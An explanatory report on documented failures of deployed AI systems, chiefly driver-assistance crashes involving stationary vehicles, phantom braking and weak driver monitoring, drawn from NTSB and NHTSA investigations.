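# Documented failures of deployed AI systems in safety-critical and business settings, and what they share

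## What counts as a failure, and how a deployed system reaches a decision

A documented failure is an event in which an AI system in real use led to harm, financial loss or a broken rule, and which left a record that other people can check. These systems take in data, draw a conclusion using a model that learned from past examples, and then act on the conclusion or pass it to someone who does. Car makers use them to steer and brake, banks to stop suspicious card payments, and hospitals to identify patients who may be getting worse. Other businesses use them to value houses, answer customers or change files. Part of a system's behaviour comes from fixed rules that engineers write around the model, and some well-documented failures lie in those rules.

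The words "in real use" exclude errors made in tests, such as a model mislabeling a photograph in a benchmark or a car hitting a foam target on a test track, because nobody was relying on the system. The definition also excludes errors that nobody acted on. If a hospital's software gives a healthy patient a high risk score but no doctor or nurse responds to it, the patient's care stays the same.

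The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) similarly distinguishes actual from potential harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Because the definition covers use as well as malfunction, a system can cause an incident while doing exactly what its designers intended. The harms listed are injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard", in the OECD wording that the trade association techUK reproduces, could plausibly lead to an incident. A car that rolls through a stop sign without hitting anyone would probably be only a hazard. It is still a documented failure, because the car broke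 a traffic rule and someone recorded it.

### What each kind of record can establish

Accident investigations give the most reliable account of a single event. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates civil aviation accidents and significant events on roads, railways and water. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes. Chief Judge Edwards noted in a US court opinion that it is not a regulator or a court in the usual sense. Its investigators can get evidence that outsiders cannot. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes of Ford cars that killed three people in 2024. Investigators examined the wrecks, read the cars' recording modules, and obtained phone records and toxicology results.

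Such a report still mixes the investigators' findings with what others told them. Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect the current generation of automatic brakes to recognise a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. The NTSB compared the crashes with the standard test protocols, which ran at lower speeds, and concluded that the circumstances were "likely" beyond the cars' collision avoidance systems, but it did not test Ford's claim. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages.

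The next source is regulators' files, which contain both manufacturers' accounts and the regulator's own findings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, explains that it regulates the design and performance of vehicles, while the states regulate human drivers and how people operate vehicles. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five business days and file a report. That report is strong evidence that the company accepted there was a problem, but weaker evidence about why the problem arose. NHTSA's own findings draw on more evidence. In its inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system, investigators analysed 956 reported crashes, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024). They set aside 489 of them, roughly half, because the data were too thin, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot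 was not in use, or the crash was unrelated to the inquiry.

A court ruling settles who was liable, which an NTSB report never does. But the court works from the evidence the parties bring, and it may not need to find out how the software reached its output. Peer-reviewed evaluations rank lower for explaining any one event, but they are the best source on how often a system errs, which single cases cannot show. Researchers compare the system's outputs with what happened to thousands of patients or customers, usually at one site and over one period, and often without access to the model.

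Company accounts are good evidence for the size of a loss because the figures are audited and subject to securities law, but the accompanying explanation is management's own. Press reports rank last as evidence. Journalists are often the first to describe a failure, and sometimes the only ones, but a report that quotes an unnamed employee or reproduces a screenshot shows little more than that someone made the allegation. Incident databases have the same strengths and gaps as the sources their compilers used.

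### From data to action

Deployed systems as different as a car and a fraud monitor reach decisions in much the same way. A model turns data from sensors, forms or transaction logs into a score or prediction, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent. A threshold (the score above which the system acts) or another rule then turns that output into an action, such as braking, blocking the payment or alerting a nurse. A person may check the action before or after it takes effect. Someone should also monitor the results and correct the system. A chatbot's prediction is text and may not pass through a numerical threshold. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act on other systems, and its nearest equivalent to a threshold is the set of permissions that determines which files or databases it can change.

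One of the two Ford crashes shows trouble at every link. In March 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E, steering itself and holding its speed on a motorway in Philadelphia, hit a stationary car at 72 mph. The NTSB reconstructed the last two seconds from the car's own data:

- **Data:** the forward camera registered no threat. The stationary car probably showed up on radar alone, 0.4 seconds before impact.
- **Model:** the software that combines camera and radar had low confidence that the object was a hazard.
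- **Threshold:** that confidence was too low to trigger emergency braking. A collision warning needed less certainty, and the car requested one within the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.
- **Human check:** the driver, impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone, did not respond.
- **Monitoring:** Ford learned of the crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators asked about it.

Fixing one link may leave the others unchanged. Better driver monitoring would not have improved the camera's performance, and improving the camera would not have helped Ford learn of the crash.

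Errors in a model often start in its training data, the past examples from which it learned its behaviour, long before the failure. Suppose a bank trains a fraud monitor on several years of card payments. The bank must label each payment as fraudulent or genuine, but it only knows for certain which ones customers disputed. It therefore uses disputes as a proxy target, a measurable quantity that the model predicts in place of what its users care about. A theft that the cardholder never noticed is labelled genuine, and a purchase that the cardholder forgot and disputed is labelled fraudulent. The model may become very good at predicting disputes and still be mediocre at finding theft.

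Distribution shift is a different problem, in which the conditions in use differ from those the model learned from. Suppose the bank trains its monitor on customers in one country, then uses it in another where people shop at different hours and spend different amounts. The labels may have been perfect, and the model may have passed every test in the first country. It will still produce scores in the second, but they may not reveal that the patterns it learned no longer hold.

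### Missed detections and false alarms

A system that sorts cases can go wrong in two directions. In a missed detection it does not act on a real hazard or case. In a false alarm it acts where there is none. Suppose the bank's monitor scores 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent (the numbers are invented):

| | Monitor stops the payment | Monitor lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
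| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 (missed detections) | 100 |
| Genuine | 160 (false alarms) | 9,740 | 9,900 |
| Total | 240 | 9,760 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 80 ÷ 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 80 ÷ 240, or 33%, so two out of every three payments the bank stops are legitimate. An advertisement could truthfully call this monitor 98.2% accurate, since it handles 9,820 of the 10,000 payments correctly. But a monitor that never stopped anything would be 99% accurate, so overall accuracy means little when the cases that matter are rare.

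Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the bank raises it, the monitor might stop only 90 payments, 60 of them fraudulent. Precision doubles to 67%, sensitivity falls to 60%, and the missed frauds rise from 20 to 40. Unless the model separates the two groups perfectly, no threshold removes both errors, so whoever sets it has to decide which error is worse. In a car, a missed detection can mean a fatal collision, and a false alarm can mean hard braking in fast traffic because the radar mistook a bridge for a stopped vehicle. The NTSB observed that false alarms are a greater concern for emergency braking than for a warning chime, and the two Ford functions had different thresholds for that reason.

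Precision also depends on how common the real cases are. If fraud falls by half, to 50 payments in 10,000, and the monitor still flags the same share of fraudulent and genuine payments, it catches 40 frauds and stops about 161 genuine payments. Its precision drops from 33% to 20%. A precision figure from one setting therefore may not hold in another, even where the sensitivity does.

### Driver assistance, driverless systems and their limits

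SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5, and US regulators use the same scale. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes, sets out the legal definitions. A Level 1 system assists with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system can control both at once, but the driver must supervise at all times. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but the human must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system, called a driverless system from here on, doesn't need a human ready to take over within its limits, and anyone on board is a passenger. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere.

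The levels describe who is responsible for what, not how well a system drives. Ford's BlueCruise, the system in use in both NTSB crashes, is Level 2 even though it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways, because they must still watch the road and take over when the automation fails. Automatic emergency braking has no level. An earlier edition of SAE's standard, *J3016* (2016), excludes it because it intervenes only for a moment. A car can have both a Level 2 system and a separate emergency brake, and in a crash like the one in Philadelphia both may fail to respond.

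Most driving systems are meant to work only under conditions the maker has chosen, including certain roads, speeds and weather. These conditions are called the operational design domain. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says that a mature automated driving system should perform the whole driving task within that domain without a driver's involvement. Level 2 systems have similar limits. Hands-free BlueCruise worked at up to 80 mph on mapped motorways with visible lane markings. Ford also allowed it in work zones with reduced speed limits, and the NTSB listed that permission among the deficiencies it found.

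A company sets the limits of the domain, and distribution shift can happen well inside them. A driverless taxi may be on an approved street in approved weather and still encounter a scene unlike anything in its training data.

### Recalls and recall queries

When a defect is found in a vehicle, the formal correction is a recall. For software, the remedy is often an update that the manufacturer sends wirelessly. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for owners, describes a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. Because this definition depends on risk, a recall can come before any crash.

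Manufacturers begin most recalls themselves, before NHTSA is involved. In other cases, NHTSA screens complaints and other data, opens an investigation and may send the company a letter requesting a recall. It can then order one. The company can challenge the order in federal court, where NHTSA must prove that a defect exists and that it concerns safety. The NTSB has no comparable power. In November 2023 it rated NHTSA's response to an NTSB recommendation on drunk-driver detection technology unacceptable, and in 2026 it could only repeat the recommendation.

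A recall query is NHTSA's inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. The agency aims to finish each one within eight months, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. *Part III Navigating NHTSA*, a guide for the car industry by the law firm Honigman, explains that complaints from owners whose vehicles still fail after the repair can trigger a query. It adds that NHTSA usually defers to the manufacturer's choice of repair and must hold a hearing before it can force a different one.

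NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot to an engineering analysis in June 2022 and discussed its findings with Tesla in late 2023. That December, Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars, stating that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient" to prevent driver misuse. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query to assess whether Tesla's remedy worked.

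## Driver assistance that did not brake for stopped vehicles

In at least 16 crashes between January 2018 and January 2022, Tesla cars on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes and road works, including fire engines, police cars and the cushioned trucks that shield road crews. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), which opened the agency's investigation, listed 11 crashes, 17 injuries and one death. Ten months later, NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) removed one of those crashes, in which the struck vehicle was out of traffic with its lights off, and added six.

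All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla intended the system for, so use on unsuitable roads does not explain them. Immediately before impact, collision warnings came on in most cases and automatic emergency braking in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact. NHTSA did not report how much the emergency braking slowed the cars, or why Autopilot disengaged when it did.

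Fortune (2022) reported that first responders had marked these scenes with flashing lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board or cones. Where NHTSA had video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph covers about 230 m. The drivers were supposed to be supervising, but the cars also had most of those 8 seconds to react.

NHTSA published no second-by-second data for the 16 crashes. The NTSB did so for the earliest of them, in Culver City, California.

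### When the vehicle ahead moves aside

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a fire truck stood diagonally across the carpool lane of Interstate 405 because of a collision on the other side of the road. Its emergency lights were flashing. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot was approaching at about 21 mph behind a large SUV or pickup. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reconstructs what followed from the car's data:

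- **7 to 4 seconds before impact:** the vehicle ahead slowed, and the gap to it shrank from 45 m to 33 m.
- **4 to 3 seconds:** that vehicle moved into the lane on the right, leaving the fire truck directly ahead of the Tesla.
- **The last 3 seconds:** the Tesla sped up towards 80 mph, the cruising speed the driver had set.
- **0.49 seconds:** the system detected a stationary object and gave a collision warning.
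- **Impact:** the Tesla hit the truck at 31 mph. Automatic emergency braking never came on. The truck was empty and nobody reported an injury.

The acceleration was normal behaviour for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead and returns to the set speed when it detects no vehicle there. The system had not yet detected the fire truck, so it treated the lane as empty.

The car had plenty of room to stop. Three seconds before impact the truck was roughly 35 m away, and at 21 mph firm braking (7 m/s²) stops a car in about 6 m. The crash happened in daylight, at 8:40 in the morning. Tesla warned in its manual that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle if the vehicle ahead moved out of the way, "especially" above 50 mph, but this car was travelling at less than half that speed when the truck came into view. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2019),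 Tesla replied that its own data showed drivers using Autopilot were safer than those without it. Even if correct, that comparison averages over all kinds of driving and does not show how the system handles a stopped truck.

In this sequence, which investigators call a cut-out, the vehicle ahead changes lanes and exposes a stationary one. The NTSB explained that the stationary vehicle is in view so briefly that the system has little time to assess the threat and brake. The problem also affects other manufacturers' cars, not only Tesla's. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, included cut-outs in a preliminary evaluation of adaptive cruise control in 2018. It found that cut-outs were challenging for the systems and that several models performed inadequately when approaching a stationary vehicle.

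The Philadelphia crash described earlier may have been another cut-out. At about 3 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a broken-down Toyota Prius was in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around them and crashed into the barriers further on. The Ford Mustang Mach-E, travelling in the same lane with BlueCruise engaged at about 71 mph in a 45 mph work zone, struck the Elantra. The drivers of both stopped cars died.

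The NTSB recovered the car's log, which records the vehicle that the combined camera and radar system detected ahead. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the system was tracking a moving vehicle 71 m away, probably the Genesis leaving the lane. The stopped Elantra was closer, at about 64 m, but the log does not show it. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, as the gap to the Elantra closed from about 50 m to 19 m, the log shows no vehicle. A picture saved by the forward camera in that interval shows the Elantra about 30 m ahead and what looks like a person beside it. The system first logged a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact.

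The log covers only the last two seconds, so the NTSB could not tell when the Genesis had changed lanes or whether it had blocked the view of the Elantra until then. At the Ford's speed, the Elantra would have been in view for about 5 seconds if no other traffic had been in the way.

The other Ford crash, in San Antonio, Texas, shows that these systems can miss a stopped vehicle even without a cut-out. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E on BlueCruise travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10, killing the Honda's driver. A Chevrolet ahead had swerved around the Honda, but its driver estimated that she saw the crash in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later. The NTSB concluded that the Ford had not been directly behind the Chevrolet and that this was not a cut-out. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet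 (about 400 m), or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on.

Emergency braking was switched on in the Ford, but the system never requested braking. Nobody knows what the camera and radar detected, because the module that should have recorded their readings saved nothing from the crash. Ford suggested that the module had lost power.

One of these three crashes was certainly a cut-out, one may have been, and one was not. When the vehicle ahead moves aside, the car has less time to react, and in Culver City this also caused the car to speed up. The more basic difficulty is recognising that something stationary is in the lane.

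### Why radar and cameras miss stationary vehicles

A radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to measure the distance to an object. A shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car doing 70 mph is behind another doing 60, the radar measures a closing speed of 10 mph, which distinguishes the car ahead from everything fixed to the ground. If the car ahead is stopped, the closing speed is 70 mph, the same as for signs, barriers and bridges. Many car radars also measure height poorly, so a bridge over the road and a car underneath it can be hard to tell apart at long range.

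The point about height is general engineering knowledge, which the NTSB did not test on these cars. But the NTSB did confirm in its 2026 report that overpasses and bridge abutments cause false detections of stationary objects. Manufacturers may therefore delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle when only the radar has detected it.

A camera can help distinguish a car from a bridge, but only if the software recognises the car, using a model trained on example images. Unusual views may be harder for the model. Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent its system from classifying a vehicle as a threat. A fire truck parked diagonally, as in Culver City, seems to be such a shape, but the NTSB had no data from the car's camera to confirm that this affected the system.

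The camera must also detect that the car is stationary, which it can do by measuring how fast the image grows. At 74.7 mph, a car 1.8 m wide seen from 150 m grows from 0.7 to 0.9 degrees of the field of view in one second. From 50 m, it grows from 2 to 6 degrees in the same time. The evidence that the car is stationary is therefore weakest at long range, when there is still time to stop. This follows from geometry, but investigators did not measure its effect in any of the crashes.

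Night makes recognition harder because an unlit car's outline may contrast little with the road. Ford warns in its manual that detection of vehicles without tail lights is limited at night. The NTSB found that the Philadelphia crash site had very little direct lighting, and the car recorded no blockage or other fault that would explain why its camera missed the Elantra. The NTSB did not measure how much darkness contributed to either crash, and the San Antonio road was lit.

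The effect of flashing lights is less certain. A bright lamp can overwhelm part of an image, and the vehicle may be almost invisible between flashes, so its appearance changes from frame to frame. That could lower the software's confidence score for a detection. Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA established that this happened in any of these crashes. In autumn 2021 Tesla released a software update to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light. NHTSA asked for information about the changes and, according to Fortune, asked why Tesla had not issued a recall.

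Many systems combine radar and a camera so that each can check the other. Tesla told the NTSB that emergency braking in the Culver City car required the two sensors to agree. The Ford system scored its confidence from 0 to 5 and needed a 5 to brake. In Philadelphia the score stayed at 0 for the last two seconds before the crash, even after the system had detected the Elantra.

Ford confirmed to investigators that its cruise control was also designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph. It defined stationary vehicles as those the sensors had never registered as moving. That included a car that had already stopped, but not one that braked to a halt while the Ford was following it. Both Fords were going faster than 65 mph, so even a confident detection would not have made the cruise control slow down. Only automatic emergency braking could have stopped them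 if the driver did not brake. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph rule.

### How speed reduces the time available

The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. The San Antonio Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, or 33.4 m/s. Assume that its brakes slow it by 7 m/s every second, which is firm braking on a dry road. It then needs

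33.4² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 80 m

to stop. At its original speed it covers 80 m in 2.4 seconds, so it must start braking at least that far ahead, and any time the system spends making up its mind comes on top.

If the brakes come on 1.5 seconds before the collision, the car loses 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 m/s and hits the stopped vehicle at 22.9 m/s, or 51 mph.

Braking systems usually use the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. At a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, the Ford is 50 m away. Braking from there delays the impact a little, and the car still hits at √(33.4² − 2 × 7 × 50) ≈ 20 m/s, or about 45 mph.

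At 45 mph (20.1 m/s), the same 1.5 seconds would be enough, because the car would be 30 m away and would need 29 m to stop. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance covered in 1.5 seconds grows only in proportion to speed. A system that recognises stopped cars at a time to collision of 1.5 seconds can therefore stop just in time at 45 mph but would still crash severely at 75 mph. To prevent the crash at 75 mph, it has to recognise them from much further away, where they are smaller in the camera image and harder to place in a lane.

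In Philadelphia, the Ford first detected the Elantra 15 m before impact. Even if it had instantly braked at full force, it would have hit the Elantra at more than 60 mph.

### Braking for nothing

With its 65 mph rule, Ford accepts missed detections to avoid false alarms. According to the NTSB, Ford was concerned that the car would mistake a sign or overpass for a stopped vehicle and slow down suddenly in front of other traffic.

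Many Tesla owners reported sudden slowing of this kind, known as phantom braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE22002, covering about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many said it happened on sunny days with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override it.

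The complaints concerned the cruise control, including when it ran as part of Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Tesla's more advanced driver assistance). NHTSA treated this as separate from automatic emergency braking, which is always active and sounds a warning when it brakes. The investigation therefore does not show how often Tesla's emergency braking activated unnecessarily.

NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, nearly all from Tesla's own records, and identified no collisions. The complaints rose and fell with news coverage and the opening of the investigation, so they don't reliably show how often the braking occurred. Investigators found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" the company's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. This doesn't establish that the switch caused the braking, but that explanation would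 make sense because a shadow can fool a camera but returns no radar echo.

An example shows what a second sensor changes. Suppose that a radar and a camera each judge whether an object ahead is a stopped car, and that their errors are independent. The numbers are invented:

| Rule for braking | Stopped cars detected, per 100 | False alarms, per 1,000 signs and bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 95 | 50 |
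| Camera alone | 90 | 10 |
| Either sensor is enough | 99.5 | 59.5 |
| Both must agree | 85.5 | 0.5 |
| Both must agree, with a better camera | 93.1 | 0.5 |

Requiring both sensors to agree before braking nearly eliminates false alarms, but the system then misses every stopped car that either sensor misses. Letting either sensor trigger the brakes catches more stopped cars but causes more false alarms. If a car passes 10,000 signs and bridges for every stopped car in its lane, it will brake needlessly five times for each real hazard it meets, even when both sensors must agree.

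In the last row, the camera detects 98 stopped cars in 100 instead of 90, with no more false alarms. The system therefore misses fewer real hazards without any more unnecessary braking. No change of rule or threshold could achieve this with the old sensors. A radar that measured height accurately could help in the same way, by separating a bridge from a car beneath it. Real sensors will do worse than the table suggests, because some conditions, such as heavy rain, can affect the camera and radar at once.

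Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking. Reports to NHTSA fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, citing the low demonstrated hazard. It added that closing the investigation did not rule out a safety defect.

Complaints could have fallen without any improvement in detection. Tesla may have made the software better at telling shadows from vehicles, or it may only have required stronger evidence before the car slowed down. Requiring stronger evidence would also have reduced complaints, but it could have caused the software to miss more real obstacles. NHTSA reported nothing about missed obstacles that would show whether detection improved.

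### Test speeds and the new braking standard

The Mach-E had done well in official braking tests, but at speeds much lower than those in either crash. When Ford built these cars, NHTSA's safety ratings tested emergency braking for a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph and collision warnings at up to 45 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, also tested braking at up to 25 mph. Euro NCAP tested at up to about 50 mph. The NTSB therefore called the systems' failure to respond effectively "not unexpected". It also concluded that if the Philadelphia Ford had kept to the 45 mph limit, the systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

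No US rule required either system when Ford built the cars. That will change under Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 and amended slightly that November. NHTSA requires collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. For most of them the deadline is 1 September 2029. According to the NTSB, the standard sets these demands:

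- Up to 62 mph, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead altogether, even a stationary one.
- Between 62 and 90 mph, emergency braking must come on, but the standard does not specify how much speed it must remove.
- The car must avoid pedestrians at up to 45 mph.
- These requirements also apply at night with dipped headlights.

At the work zone's 45 mph limit, a car meeting the standard would have had to stop short of the Elantra. At the speeds the two Fords were travelling, it would only have had to brake before impact, and the benefit would depend on how early it started braking. The NTSB gave the example of a car at 74 mph that starts braking 146 feet (45 m) from a stopped vehicle, the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. At the NTSB's assumed braking of about 9.8 m/s², which is harder than in the example above, the car would still hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. But according to a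 2020 study by Doecke and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. A system that braked only half a second before impact could also meet the standard at 74 mph, with almost none of this benefit.

The standard's tests with a vehicle ahead cover one that is stopped, moving more slowly or braking, but not a cut-out. Euro NCAP tests cut-outs only at up to 56 mph and with a moving vehicle hidden behind the one that pulls away, and it has not run those tests on a Mach-E. A car could pass all of these tests and still fail to stop in a situation like Culver City's.

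The US deadline may also move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry association, asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. In March 2026, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins, the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years. The deadline remains 2029 unless the department adopts such a change.

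## Why the supervising drivers did not step in

When a Level 2 system does not brake for a stopped vehicle, the driver is the only safeguard left. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024, covered hundreds of crashes that the driver did not prevent either. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and based its conclusions on 467. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. In 111, the car left the road after the driver, apparently by accident, switched off the automatic steering. In 145, the car lost traction on a slippery surface such as a wet road.

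### Which crashes NHTSA counted

In all 956 crashes, someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on at the time or shortly before. Investigators examined 446 of them, from early 2018 to August 2022, in detail, using video from the cars' cameras, crash recorders and data logs. For the other 510, from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video or logs for only some. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts the crashes as follows:

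| Type of crash | Used in the conclusions | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | Yes | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of grip | Yes | 145 | 0 |
| Accidental override of the steering | Yes | 111 | 0 |
| Other vehicle at fault | No | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data | No | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated | No | 81 | 7 |
| Test version of Full Self-Driving in use | No | 75 | 1 |
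| Other | No | 37 | 0 |
| Total | | 956 | 29 |

These exclusions probably make 467 an undercount. Some of the 131 crashes with too little data probably belonged in the count, about 74 if they resembled the rest. An attentive driver might also have avoided some of the crashes that another vehicle caused. The figure of 13 fatal crashes is therefore a minimum, and NHTSA wrote "at least 13".

The review cannot show how often supervision works, because a driver who notices a stopped truck and brakes in time leaves no crash to report. It also does not give a reliable crash rate. Tesla learns mostly of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only if the car has a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna. Airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021. NHTSA therefore considered the circumstances of crashes as well as their number when it compared Tesla with other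 makers.

### How long the hazard was visible

For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed group, investigators could work out how long before the crash an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. This was at least 10 seconds in 19 crashes, 5 to 10 seconds in 40, 2 to 5 seconds in 42, and less than 2 seconds in 8. The driver had five seconds or more in 59 of the 109 crashes (54%).

Five seconds' warning is usually enough to stop. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a stationary vehicle five seconds ahead is 145 m away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 7 m/s², covers 44 m before braking and 60 m while braking, and so stops about 40 m short of the vehicle. With only two seconds' warning, the same driver would still hit it at about 57 mph. NHTSA argued, correctly, that an attentive driver could at least have reduced the severity of such late-developing crashes, but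 the case that the driver should have prevented the crash is much stronger for the 59.

In 135 incidents for which the data showed the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% either did not steer or steered that late. These percentages describe only drivers who crashed, so they are weak evidence about Autopilot users in general. Together with the visibility times, though, they rule out the possibility that most of these drivers saw the danger but lacked the distance to avoid it.

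One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

The override crashes involved a different kind of inattention, in which drivers apparently did not realise that they had taken over the steering. Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, the automatic steering switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. Of the 55 such crashes in the detailed group, 43 happened within five seconds of the override.

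Before the December 2023 recall, Tesla's system was supposed to prevent this kind of inattention by monitoring the driver. NHTSA found that the drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling" the system's criteria for attention.

### How cars check on the driver

The older method measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. A hand resting on the wheel usually turns it slightly, and a sensor detects the force. If the sensor detects no force for a set time, the car displays a warning and then more insistent ones. In the version of Ford's BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel, the first warning comes after 15 seconds.

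Torque on the steering wheel shows at most that a hand is there. A driver can rest one hand on the wheel and read a phone with the other, or tug the wheel whenever a warning appears. Some drivers may hang a weight on it, a trick that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety now includes in its tests. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, that the agency had already investigated. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip, and the system detected torque for 25 seconds, about 1% of the time. The driver may have held the wheel for longer, since a light grip may not register, but the check allowed the trip to continue either way.

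A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence. Ford's sits on top of the steering column and tracks the driver's eyes and head. Software assigns each gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell, and counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windscreen. If the driver looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the car gives a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration or similar physical signal, and finally slows to about 6 mph or stops.

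The weakness was that a single 0.2-second look at the windscreen reset the timer to zero. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, watching the road 4% of the time without getting a warning. At the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, the car would travel 160 m each time the driver looked away.

The San Antonio driver did something similar. He was following directions to a charging station on the central screen, and the camera module recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

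- screen for 1.4 seconds, then road for 0.4
- screen for 1.6 seconds, then road for 0.4
- screen for 1.0 second, then road for 0.2

The driver received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after looking away from the road for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds, he watched the road for only one, but the software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds in total. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

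Euro NCAP uses a stricter rule for its top ratings. The car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver exceeded that limit. Another warning might not have changed what he did, since he had gone back to the screen after the previous two.

In Philadelphia, the camera failed in a different way. It recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact, and the software rated her as attentive with high confidence. But an image from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb around it. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held there, first upright and then sideways. Both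 times, the software classified him as looking at the windscreen. The camera points at the driver's face from the steering column, so its view did not include objects between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

The NTSB concluded only that the driver was "likely" using a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, and investigators never obtained the phone to check for other activity.

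The camera system was not designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. Ford has a separate function that checks a driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, but it cannot work while the car is steering itself.

### Watching a system that seldom fails

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation", a paper about the control of industrial processes. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. Operators are often left with the hardest part, noticing a failure and taking over at once. They must do this with less practice than before, after long uneventful periods. Bainbridge pointed out that even motivated people cannot keep a close watch for long when they have very little to see.

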